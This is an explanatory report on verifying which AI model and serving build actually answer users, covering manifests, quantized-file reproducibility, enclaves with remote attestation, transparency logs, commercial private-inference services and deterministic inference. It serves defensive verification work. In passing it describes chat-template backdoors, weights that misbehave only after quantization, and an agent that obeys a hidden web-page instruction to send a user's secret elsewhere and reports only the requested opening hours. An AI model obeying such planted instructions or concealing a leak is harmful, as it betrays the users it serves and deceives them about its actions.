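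Hardware might verify the training record without a second training run. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, used a security chip to record hashes of the software and data used in a training run and of the resulting weights. Their prototype worked only for fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model, and no third party had audited it. It also could not detect poisoned data.

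For now, certification of an AI model has to start from the finished weights. The laboratory hashes them, tests them as they are, and treats the developer's account of the training as an unverified claim.

### A manifest for the parcel chatbot

The laboratory must also record everything around the weights. If the online shop's manifest omits a line, the shop or an attacker can change that part of the service, and every hash in the manifest will still match. These are some changes that could slip through:

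| Line in the manifest | What the laboratory should record | What could change unnoticed if the line were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hashes of the files the server loads, including any quantized version | The shop switches to a cheaper model |
| Tokenizer | Hash | Customers' words turn into different tokens |
| Chat template | Hash | An attacker adds an instruction to every conversation |
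| Engine image | Hash of the engine packaged with its libraries, plus the start-up options | An update discards valid tool calls |
| Sampler settings | Temperature, top-p, top-k, and whether a request can override them | The temperature rises from 0.6 to 1.2, and answers become erratic |
| System prompt | Hash of the text | The shop deletes the rule against revealing addresses |
| Filters | Hashes of the program and any weights it uses, plus the blocking threshold | The threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and more harmful answers get through |
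| Hardware | Processor model and firmware version | The shop moves to processors on which the engine has a fault |

The chat template is easy to overlook because it is a small text file that comes with the model. If the manifest covers everything except the template, an attacker could edit it to add a hidden instruction to any customer question containing the word "refund", telling the model to recommend a fraudulent website. The hashes of the weights, the engine and the system prompt would all still match. Two research groups showed in 2026 that attackers can hide backdoors in chat templates without changing the weights.

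A line in the manifest can also be too vague. Engine images usually have labels such as "latest", which a publisher can later attach to a new image, so the manifest needs the image's hash. If the manifest gives the temperature but not top-k, the engine will use a default top-k, which may come from a settings file that nobody hashed. A system prompt that includes today's date would have a new hash every day, so the laboratory can hash the prompt with the date left blank and record the rule for filling it in.

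Some parts of a build have no file that the laboratory can hash. For example, if the shop sends each answer to another company's filtering service, the manifest can list that service's name and version, but the company could change the filter without telling the shop. The laboratory could refuse to certify a build with such a part, or state that the certificate does not cover that part.

A developer's signature usually covers only the first few lines of a service's manifest, because the operator chooses the engine, the prompt and the filters. The laboratory therefore has to sign a manifest for the whole service.

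### Can anyone check a quantized file?

Quantization makes it harder to tie even the weights to the version that was tested. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and less than 5 gigabytes when quantized to roughly 4 bits. Developers often publish and sign the large version, and somebody else publishes the small version that people run.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) investigated whether outsiders can confirm that a small model file came from the published original. They studied GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on a personal computer.

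The quantization program divides the weights into blocks, chooses a scale for each block, and stores each weight as a small whole number. With a scale of 0.02, the number 7 stands for a weight of about 0.14. For most of these formats, the program searches for the scale that gives the smallest overall error. It can also use a calibration file, which indicates the weights that matter most when the model processes typical text. Unlike training, quantization needs only an ordinary computer and no secret data, so in principle anyone can repeat it.

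In August 2026 Liu and Tsai examined one file from each of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, except for two that contained no suitable file. They checked whether an outsider could get the original weights and any calibration file, and whether the publisher had recorded the version of the quantization program and the environment in which it was compiled. None of the 198 files met all these conditions.

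That result is partly due to the GGUF format, which has no field for the program's version or the build environment. Nineteen publishers' descriptions, known as model cards, gave the version of llama.cpp, but none gave the compiler, the processor type or the relevant arithmetic setting. The original weights and any calibration file were available for up to 148 of the repositories. The files might therefore still be reproducible, but publishers don't record enough information to do it.

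### Two missing details

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories of Qwen models, whose publisher had disclosed more than most. Using only the published originals, the calibration files and the version of llama.cpp given on the model cards, they reproduced one file.

Part of the difficulty was that "Q4_K_M", the usual label for a type of 4-bit file, does not fully describe the contents. The publisher had kept some groups of weights at higher precision. A verifier can read these choices from the finished file, but the standard Q4_K_M option does not recreate them. Liu and Tsai reproduced none of the publisher's 23 quantized versions of the smallest Qwen model from the label, but they reproduced all 23 once they copied the precision of each group.

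The other missing detail was a compiler setting that affects rounding. To calculate $a \times b + c$, some processors round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others can combine the two operations and round only once. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates $1.23 \times 1.15 - 1.41$. The exact product is 1.4145. Rounding it to 1.41 before subtracting gives 0, while rounding only at the end gives 0.0045. When two scales are almost equally good, a difference like this can change which one the program picks, and therefore which numbers it stores.

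| What Liu and Tsai used | Files reproduced on x86 (ordinary PC) processors | Files reproduced on ARM processors |
|---|---|---|
| Published files and model card only | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Also the precision of each group of weights | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Also the compiler setting that keeps the operations separate | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The compiler setting made no difference on the x86 processors because the standard build there already kept the operations separate. On ARM, two of the remaining files differed only in how they stored blocks of zeros, which has no effect on the model. The file that failed on both types of processor came from an older version of llama.cpp, which adapts to the exact processor it is compiled on. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations but did not find the one the publisher had used.

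In a separate experiment, one model was quantized into four formats on an Apple computer and a Linux PC. Three of the four files differed between the machines with standard builds, but all four matched with the compiler setting. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750 with the setting, a 0.06% difference too small to distinguish from chance. A proposal to make the setting the default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026. It seems well worth adopting, since it would let a verifier rely on a hash comparison without owning the same kind of computer as the publisher.

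The publisher must also supply the calibration file itself. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same model and the same text, none of its 186 entries exactly matched the original. The differences were typically about 0.005%, but they changed 141 of the 335 groups of weights in the quantized model.

These results come from llama.cpp on ordinary processors, and mostly from one publisher's copies of one family of models. Large providers often quantize on graphics processors with other tools, which Liu and Tsai did not test. If those tools can't produce the same file each time, a verifier may have to rely on secure hardware to report which program ran.

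### Why a close match is not enough

A verifier could accept small differences instead of requiring identical bytes. Liu and Tsai also tested this idea and found that untampered builds on different machines differed in about 0.2% of the weights in one format, usually by tiny amounts. Careless tampering stood out because it changed weights by larger amounts. But a verifier who did not know how the publisher had compiled the program had to tolerate so much variation that an attacker could hide about two million random edits in a model with 1.5 billion weights.

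Random edits would probably achieve little, so Liu and Tsai also tried deliberate ones. They slightly changed the weights for a single word, which made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their three statistical checks detected the change, but an exact comparison would have.

Checking a random sample of the file doesn't help much either, because it can easily miss a small change. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million large blocks. If the verifier recomputes a random 1% of them, the chance of finding an altered block is about 63% when an attacker has changed 100 blocks and 1% when the attacker has changed only one.

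### What a signature on the quantized file leaves open

Suppose the developer signs the original weights, and a volunteer makes and signs a 4-bit version. Both signatures are valid, but they don't link the 4-bit version to the original. The volunteer could have edited the weights during the conversion and still signed the result.

Liu and Tsai therefore want whoever does the conversion to sign a list of everything that went into it: the hash of the original weights, the precision of each group of weights, the hash of the calibration file, the program's version and build settings, and the tokenizer and chat template. Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and publish whether their hashes matched. If the same inputs always produce the same bytes, one honest rebuilder can expose a file that wasn't made from the listed inputs, and ordinary users don't have to repeat the conversion.

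How much a certifier needs to repeat the conversion depends on which file the laboratory tested. If it tested the 4-bit file, the hash of that file is enough to identify it later, though repeating the conversion could still expose tampering that the tests missed. If the laboratory tested only the 16-bit original, reproducing the 4-bit file proves that it is an unaltered conversion of the original. The test results may still not apply to the 4-bit file, so the laboratory should test the version that people will use.

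Testing only the original is also dangerous because its developer may be the attacker. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira and colleagues described how to prepare weights that behave well at full precision and misbehave after quantization. Anyone who repeats the conversion will get the same harmful file, because the conversion was done correctly and the fault is in the original. Liu and Tsai briefly tried the attack on a small model without success, but they accept that their method could not detect it. A laboratory that tests the quantized file may see the harmful behaviour, unless the attacker has also made it depend on a rare phrase that the laboratory never tries.

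## How can a remote server prove which software it is running, and how does tampering show?

Anyone who downloads a model can hash its files, but a customer of the parcel chatbot only receives text from a computer in somebody else's data centre. The customer could ask that computer for its hashes, but an altered server could return the certified values, much as an altered slot machine could. With remote attestation, the server's processor records what the server loads and signs the record with a key that the operator can't read.

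The chip also has to stop the operator from changing the software afterwards. It does this with a trusted execution environment (TEE), often called an enclave, which isolates a program from everything else on the machine and encrypts its memory. Even administrators who control the rest of the computer should not be able to read or alter the program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP can isolate a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), which is big enough to hold an inference engine.

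### From startup to a signed report

Suppose the shop runs its chatbot in such a virtual machine, and a customer's app wants to check it before sending a question:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware hashes the first software to load. That software hashes the next component before running it, and so on up to the inference engine. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
2. The app sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
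3. The virtual machine creates a new pair of keys for an encrypted connection. It passes the public key and the nonce to the hardware.
4. The hardware signs a report containing the measurements, the nonce and the public key. The signing key stays inside the chip, and a certificate from the chip maker shows that it belongs to a genuine chip.
5. The app checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurements with those of the certified build.
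6. If everything matches, the app uses the public key to set up a connection that only this virtual machine can decrypt.

The hardware doesn't need to store a long list of measurements. It can combine them into one running value. If $c_i$ is the $i$-th component to load, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two strings end to end, the value after each step is

$$m_i = H\big(m_{i-1} \,\|\, H(c_i)\big).$$

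Software can add to the running value but can't reset it. If the operator alters the inference engine, its hash changes, and so does every later value. To hide this, the altered engine would have to find an input that leads back to the certified value, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. Each component has to hash the next one before starting it, since a malicious component that was already running could report a false hash.

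*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three things to check in a server's report: the signature, which shows that the report came from real hardware; the measurement, which shows which software the machine started with; and the nonce, which shows that the report is new. An early version of WhatsApp's AI service lacked this last protection, according to *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits. An attacker who broke into one enclave once could have saved its report and keys, then used them to impersonate the service indefinitely. Meta, WhatsApp's owner, fixed this before launch by including a random value from each user's connection in the report.

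The public key in the report prevents a different trick, in which the shop keeps one certified server to answer challenges and passes that server's reports to customers who are really connected to a cheaper one. Binding the report to the connection this way is called attested TLS, after the protocol that secures ordinary web traffic. It would also help with accidents such as Anthropic's routing bug, which sent requests to the wrong servers. An app that checked every connection could have refused any server whose configuration did not match.

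Someone has to act on the result of attestation. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes standards for this technology, warns that attestation does nothing for security if the verifier files the reports unread. Most customers would reach the parcel chatbot through the shop's own web page, so the shop would supply the program that checks the shop. Customers would need checking software from someone else, such as the certification body or the maker of their browser.

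### Adding the GPU and the weights

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips, which are separate from the main processor and have their own memory. An enclave on the main processor gives limited protection if the operator can read or change the data on its way to the GPU. Some newer GPUs, including NVIDIA's H100, therefore have a confidential mode. The virtual machine checks that the GPU is genuine and in the right mode, then treats it as part of the protected area and encrypts the traffic between them. The computer's main operating system carries the encrypted data but can't read it.

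Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, written with the security company Pattern Labs, calls this native support. It also describes an alternative, bridging from an enclave on the main processor to the accelerator.

The weights are too large to include in the startup software, and an enclave may have no permanent storage, so they have to be loaded after it starts and checked separately. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) have the enclave hash the weights it receives and stop if the hash doesn't match the expected value.

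This lets a small measurement cover a huge file. If the expected hash is part of the measured software, the shop would have to change either the hash or the code that checks it to load different weights, and either change would alter the measurement. The same method works for the system prompt, the filters and the sampler settings. The attestation does not cover any file that the measured software loads without checking, even if the laboratory listed that file in the manifest.

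A developer can restrict which software runs a model by keeping its weights encrypted. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a system that decrypts the model only after attestation succeeds. A developer worried about theft would want this anyway, and it could also support certification if whoever holds the key releases it only to the certified build. It wouldn't restrict a provider that already has an unencrypted copy, as any provider of a published model does.

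### Seals and hash chains

Attestation assumes that nobody has tampered with the hardware. Physical seals help reveal tampering, although they can't stop a determined intruder. Apple uses both seals and electronic checks for the servers behind Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company takes high-resolution images of the components during manufacturing, then seals each server and activates a tamper switch. Apple's staff inspect the servers again at the data centre, and an outside observer monitors the process. Each server that passes gets a certificate, and Apple's devices won't send data to a server without one.

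Records also need to reveal tampering, because a shop that has served an uncertified build might later want to delete that from the records. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If the shop alters entry 3, the new hash won't match the one stored in entry 4. Correcting entry 4 causes a mismatch in entry 5, and so on to the end. An auditor who has kept only the latest hash can therefore detect a change anywhere in the history.

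Checking one entry is slow, however. To confirm that entry 3 leads to the latest hash in a chain of a million entries, an auditor has to compute nearly a million hashes.

### Finding one entry in a million

A Merkle tree is much faster. Suppose a log has eight entries with hashes $h_1$ to $h_8$. The log's software joins each pair of neighbouring hashes and hashes the result, which gives $h_{12}$, $h_{34}$, $h_{56}$ and $h_{78}$. It repeats this to get $h_{1234}$ and $h_{5678}$, then once more to get a single value called the root. The operator signs and publishes the root, which depends on every entry.

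Suppose entry 3 records the certified build of the chatbot. To prove that the log contains it, the operator sends the app the entry and three hashes: $h_4$, $h_{12}$ and $h_{5678}$. The app computes $h_3$ from the entry itself, and then

$$h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \qquad h_{1234} = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34}), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{1234} \,\|\, h_{5678}).$$

If the result equals the published root, the entry is in the log. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries (about $2^{20}$) needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

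An auditor can also use the tree to check that the operator has only added entries. Suppose the auditor saved the root, $h_{1234}$, when the log had four entries. When the log has eight, the operator sends $h_{5678}$, and the auditor checks that hashing the two together gives the new root. If the operator had rewritten entry 3 in the meantime, this check would fail.

*Composable Attestation* (Sun and Evans, 2026) proposes using Merkle trees for the parts of an AI system as well, such as its hardware, libraries and weights. If the shop changes one part, it only has to recalculate the hashes on the path from that part to the root.

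A public log built this way is called a transparency log. If users accept only logged builds, an operator can't serve them a malicious build without leaving a permanent record of it, though the log doesn't ensure that anyone reads the entries or inspects the software.

### Two versions of the same log

A dishonest operator could keep two logs, showing the laboratory one that lists only certified builds and showing customers another that also lists a cheap uncertified build. Each log would have a valid root and every proof would verify, because a Merkle tree only shows that a single log is consistent with itself. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) call this a split view in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*. They also warn about rollback, in which the operator shows an old version of the log that lacks the latest entries.

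The laboratory and the customers could discover the split by comparing roots, but customers seldom talk to laboratories. Independent organisations called witnesses can do it for them. Each witness remembers the last root it signed, and signs the operator's next root only if the new log extends the old one. The customer's app accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

Suppose the app requires signatures from three of five witnesses. To get two conflicting logs accepted, the operator needs three signatures on each, or six in all, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. If the app requires $k$ signatures from $n$ witnesses, at least $2k-n$ witnesses have to cheat. Requiring four out of five raises that minimum from one to three, but then the app can't accept a new root if two witnesses are offline.

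Another approach is to run the log in an enclave so that the operator can't rewrite it. But the operator could still start two copies of the same log software, and both would pass attestation. Shiina and colleagues therefore give each log its own key. Users check that the AI service writes to the log that holds that key, and that the records they read come from the same log.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

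Apple's system, announced in 2024, combines most of these ideas. The user's device encrypts each request only for servers whose measurements appear in a public transparency log, so Apple can't use an unlogged build even by mistake. The servers have no remote shell, the tool administrators normally use to log in and inspect a machine, and can't load extra code while running.

Apple promised to publish the software image of every production build, including the operating system and applications, along with some of the source code, within 90 days of the build entering the log. Outsiders may have no chance to inspect a build while it is new, but Apple can't later deny having used it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers list the releases, check the log, download the software and run it on a Mac with demonstration models. Apple also pays rewards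 for reports of serious flaws.

Apple also makes it hard to single out a particular user's requests, which may be just as useful to a certifier. Requests reach Apple through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address, and the equipment that assigns requests to servers can't read the questions. Apple designed this to protect individual users from attackers, but it would also make it hard for a dishonest provider to recognise an auditor and send the auditor's questions to a better model.

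In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple still decides which software its devices trust, and that a permanent ledger lists all the Google hardware in the service. For components that could leak data, attestation relies on at least two independent makers, so compromising one maker should not be enough to fake an attestation. Apple planned to phase in all the protections during a summer preview. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that an updated security guide was due later in the year.

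### WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta can't read them, so Meta's servers normally can't summarise them. Meta's *Building private processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) introduced an optional service that runs such AI features in enclaves, using AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. A certifier would want hashes of both the enclave software and the model's prompts. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), the internet company Cloudflare keeps the transparency logs, which include both.

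Meta hired two security companies, Trail of Bits and NCC Group, to look for faults. Together they reported 49, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. Trail of Bits found 28 and rated eight of them highly severe.

Two of those faults involved data that the system used but did not measure. One was a configuration file that the enclave read after the hardware had taken its measurements. A malicious employee could have added a setting that loaded hostile code, and the attestation sent to users' phones would still have looked valid. The other was a set of tables that the operating system uses to identify the computer's devices. A false entry could have given an imaginary device access to protected memory. Meta now restricts the settings and checks the tables during startup.

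Another fault was in how WhatsApp checked for security updates. AMD regularly fixes flaws in its firmware, and WhatsApp was supposed to reject chips running old versions. But it relied on the version number that the firmware itself reported, so compromised old firmware could have reported a newer one. WhatsApp now takes the number from a certificate signed by AMD.

Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 faults and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, which were minor, and explained why. Trail of Bits also reported that outsiders still had trouble reproducing the enclave software from its source.

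Trail of Bits concluded that the basic approach is sound if developers get hundreds of details right. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) are less optimistic about using the approach for private messages.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's service also handles AI tasks too heavy for a phone. The models run on Google's own TPU chips, while the servers that receive and route requests and filter the answers run in enclaves. Google commissioned ten consultants from NCC Group to review the service in 2025. Their report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), lists 11 findings, three of medium risk and none higher.

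Google's design differs from Apple's in that the user's phone relies on Google to check the server's attestation. The phone encrypts its data with a key that Google stores, and Google's internal systems let a server use the matching private key only after verifying the server's software. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the system protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google as a whole could still expose their data by authorising a modified server.

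Outsiders could inspect much less of Google's system than of Apple's. Google published the hashes of its programs but not the programs themselves, and auditors needed its permission to do a proper check. The reviewers sometimes had to rely on Google too. They lacked access to the systems that would show whether a crash saved users' data to a file, so Google demonstrated over a shared screen that it did not. They also couldn't tell whether the log included every configuration file that affected security, the kind of gap that caused trouble at WhatsApp.

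One minor finding shows why a manifest should specify where each value ends and the next begins. Google identified a set of signing keys by joining three values with spaces and hashing the result. The values "david", "alice bob" and "charlie" produce the same text as "david", "alice" and "bob charlie", so two different configurations share a fingerprint even though the hash function works correctly.

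Google said it planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence and more of the software. In June 2026, *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open alternative, still described Google's assurances as hard to verify because the code was closed and no program was available for inspection.

### Who offers attested inference now

Microsoft has one of the more developed services among large providers that sell AI to businesses. Its confidential inferencing on Azure runs a language model in a protected virtual machine. Bicakci writes that Microsoft provides a publicly verifiable policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt. The policy therefore covers several of the items in the parcel chatbot's manifest.

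OpenAI is at an earlier stage, having begun testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers on 25 November 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). The Canadian company Cohere announced confidential inference in September. It plans to publish its full serving stack so that independent auditors can confirm that the stack doesn't record or leak data (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Anthropic has published a design, but without an implementation that others could deploy, according to *OpenPcc*. Smaller providers such as NEAR AI and Phala already sell attested inference as their main attraction.

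Companies can also build their own service on rented hardware. InfoQ reports that Google Cloud is previewing confidential machines with GPUs cheaper than the H100, and that the certificate company DigiCert provides a check on these machines that doesn't depend on Google.

These services are all designed mainly to protect customers' data, so the published audits checked for leaks and did not test how the models behave. The provider usually decides which builds are acceptable. A certification scheme could use the same hardware and logs, but the customer's software would accept only measurements that the laboratory had signed.

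### Tying a test score to the model that answers

Schnabl and colleagues designed a system of this kind. It works in three stages, each inside an enclave.

In an optional first stage, the enclave quantizes the developer's weights to make a smaller model and signs a statement containing the hashes of both versions. Others can use this statement to confirm where the smaller model came from without repeating the conversion, which avoids the compiler and rounding problems that Liu and Tsai encountered.

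In the second stage, the developer sends the encrypted model to the enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions. The developer can't see the questions in advance, and the auditor can't copy the weights. The enclave runs the test, releases one overall score, and signs a statement linking the score to the hashes of the model and the test. This statement goes into a transparency log.

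In the third stage, a new enclave serves the public. It fetches the statement from the log, hashes the weights it received, and stops if they are not the tested ones. The user gets a signed statement with every answer, linking the question, the answer, the model and the score. If the parcel chatbot gave a customer dangerous advice, the customer could show a regulator that the tested model had produced it.

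Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud, using a version of the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. The prototype's enclaves could not use GPUs, which made it slow and expensive:

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Processor with enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 |
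| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave made the processor about 2.2 times as expensive to use. The paper gives the prototype's total cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure is for the processor without the enclave. With the enclave, the cost is about 48 times that of a GPU.

An audit would still be affordable. If a laboratory sent 3,000 requests and the model wrote 300 tokens in reply to each, the 900,000 tokens would cost about $52 and take almost six days in the enclave, compared with $1 and about 75 minutes on the GPU. But the enclave would be too expensive and too slow for serving the public. A billion tokens a month would cost $58,000 instead of $1,200, and a customer would wait nearly two minutes for a 200-token answer.

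Most of the extra cost comes from the lack of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a production version with confidential GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU inference, which would bring the monthly bill down to about $6,000, but they did not test this. Shiina and colleagues ran a model on an H100 in confidential mode and found that recording every disclosure of users' data made tasks only 0.44% slower. Both sides of that comparison used confidential mode, so it doesn't show how much the mode itself slows tasks.

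The prototype's memory limits also required a 4-bit model. It answered 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9% for the 16-bit version on the GPU, which also had room for longer inputs. This matters because the design lets a developer test the smaller version and serve the larger one, assuming the first is a fair approximation of the second. The enclave can prove that the two are related, but not that this assumption holds.

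Bicakci applies a similar idea to individual decisions by an AI model that helps a public agency assess grant applications. The enclave signs a record linking the applicant's document, the model, the scoring rules and the result. A rejected applicant could then have an auditor confirm that the agency used the approved model on the unaltered application. As Bicakci points out, this would not show that the model judged the application well.

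### When the attested software has a flaw

Between 6 and 8 November 2026, an attacker ran malicious code inside NEAR AI's enclaves. Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that the attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source engine that served the models, and another in NEAR AI's own software. The enclave hardware worked as intended and measured the software correctly, but the software was vulnerable. A startup measurement doesn't change when somebody takes over a running program, so a customer who checked the attestation during the attack might have noticed nothing.

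Volunteers had nearly prevented it. A company called teemoon had reviewed every NEAR AI build since July. In August it warned that part of SGLang had no password, but it missed the two flaws that made this exploitable. Another provider, Venice, had a weakness that would have let insiders read users' answers. Four volunteer reviews since March had missed it, including one by Miller. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these small providers share.

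A researcher exposed a breach at Phala by planting fake secrets in prompts to see whether anyone would use them. The affected server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, so the enclave wasn't protecting it. Anyone who strictly checked every connection should have rejected that server. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many AI providers, disconnected Phala and so removed most of its traffic. The case suggests that planted secrets and similar tests remain useful even when a provider advertises attestation.

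Some parts of a service are outside the enclave. The parcel chatbot gets its delivery dates from a database, and attestation of the chatbot cannot reveal errors in that database. Outside services can also mislead the model. Shiina and colleagues demonstrated this with an AI agent that had promised to keep a user's secret. When the user asked for a café's opening hours, the agent fetched a web page containing a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address. The agent sent it and told the user only the opening hours. Their system would not have prevented the leak, but it records all outgoing data before it leaves the enclave, so the user could have discovered the leak.

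False alarms are also a problem, because operators will be tempted to switch the checks off if genuine servers are rejected too often. Suppose a large system needs 1,000 devices working together, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly failing its daily check. The chance that at least one fails on a given day is $1 - 0.9999^{1000}$, or about 10%. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one wrong result can condemn hardware worth millions of dollars.

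### Trusting the chip maker

Every attestation depends on trusting the company that made the chip and certified its key. A dishonest maker could certify a key that isn't inside any chip, or build hardware that leaks data. Anderson and colleagues consider some such trust unavoidable for now. It is possible to compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, but for modern AI this is many orders of magnitude slower.

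The chip maker and the operator used to be separate companies, so fraud would usually have required both to take part. That is changing as cloud companies make more of their own chips. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, Amazon provided both the enclave technology and the servers.

A laboratory could repeat its test on hardware from several makers. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes the results more trustworthy but the developer's weights harder to keep secret. Suppose there are three makers, each with an independent 5% chance of being compromised. The chance that all three are compromised, leaving no result anyone can trust, is about 0.01%. But the weights would have been on all three makers' hardware, and the chance that at least one maker leaks them is about 14%.

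Researchers with physical access to servers have extracted attestation keys, which can be used to sign false reports that look genuine. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), an advisory on such research, confirms that Intel's protections are not meant to withstand physical attacks of this type. Such attacks are a bigger problem for certification than for many other uses of enclaves. A company that rents a cloud server can usually assume that the provider won't attack its own hardware, but a certifier has to consider that the operator, which has the servers in its own building, may be cheating.

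How much this matters depends on what the operator stands to gain. The shop is unlikely to attack a processor to save a little money on its chatbot, so attestation would catch the likely problems, such as a wrong version or an undisclosed switch to a cheaper model. A government hiding a military AI system from treaty inspectors has far more money and motivation, and might be able to compel a chip maker to help. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor or control AI systems in use, including attestation, and rated none as adequate against a highly capable state that operates the system itself.

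## Can an AI output be verified by computing it again?

A certifier that doesn't trust the operator's chips can do the computation itself. It takes a question and its answer from the parcel chatbot's records, gives the question to its own copy of the certified build, and compares the new answer with the recorded one. The two would probably differ if the shop had secretly switched to a cheaper model, but they may also differ if the shop ran the certified build.

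Sampling causes some of the variation, and the certifier can repeat the random choices if it knows the seed. But answers vary even at temperature zero, when the engine always takes the highest-scoring token. In 2025 the US company Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open-weight model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, according to *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of language models.

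### Why identical requests get different answers

The differences come from rounding, which makes a total depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of the company's findings, gives an example with three numbers:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.$$

If the computer adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ first, the 0.1 is lost to rounding. Rounding differences inside a language model are usually much smaller, but each token's score depends on many long sums.

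A GPU divides these sums among many small processing units. A program called a kernel carries out each operation and decides how to divide the work. Inference engines process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide the work depends on the size of the batch. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that with a small batch, a kernel often cuts each sum into parts, adds the parts in parallel and then combines them. With a larger batch, it may add each sum without splitting it. The rounding in one customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other requests are in the batch.

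The same kernel usually gives exactly the same result if it runs twice on a batch of the same size, but the batch size varies with the load on the server. Many engineers had blamed parallel processing for differing results, because the units can finish in an unpredictable order. That order matters only if a kernel uses atomic additions, in which each unit adds its result to a shared total as soon as it is ready. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines' finding that a typical pass through a language model contains "not a single atomic add".

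When a rounding difference changes which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, the rest of the answer usually changes too, because the model chooses each token based on the ones before it. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time, then again on a busy server. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and almost none matched after it. Comparing whole answers would therefore make many honest operators look dishonest. A certifier can instead feed the recorded answer back into the model and check each next token separately, so that one difference doesn't affect the later checks.

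### Making the engine add in a fixed order

To fix this, Thinking Machines wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the inference engine SGLang soon adopted them. vLLM took up the same approach.

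The kernels were slow at first because they couldn't use the fastest method for each batch. Thinking Machines lost about 20% of its throughput, the number of tokens a server handles per second. Gond and colleagues measured losses of 24–36% in SGLang. The slowdown also affects customers who don't need repeatable answers. In one test, a server with 11 requests produced 931 tokens per second in normal mode. When a single request needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415.

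At least one company has since reduced this overhead. In 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the batch-invariant kernels it wrote for its V4 models added very little. Operators of other models may need to do similar engineering to get the same result.

LLM-42, a system from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, keeps most of the ordinary kernels and corrects their output afterwards. It writes some tokens at full speed, then checks them by replaying them in a group of fixed size, so that the kernels always add in the same order. The customer sees only words that have passed this check. Suppose the chatbot has written "Your parcel arrives on Tuesday", but the replay produces "tomorrow" after "arrives". LLM-42 keeps the first three words, replaces "on" with "tomorrow", discards "Tuesday" and continues from there. It also replaces the engine's stored intermediate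 results with those from the replay, so that old rounding differences can't affect later tokens.

Replaying is fast because the model can process many known tokens at once, whereas it has to generate new ones one at a time. But the engine had to redo 6.8% of its work with groups of 32 tokens and 46% with groups of 256, because one difference makes it discard the rest of the group. Small groups use the GPU inefficiently, so LLM-42 replays small groups from several requests together. In the test with 11 requests, it produced 911 tokens per second. Gond and colleagues tested it on only one model, with 8 billion weights.

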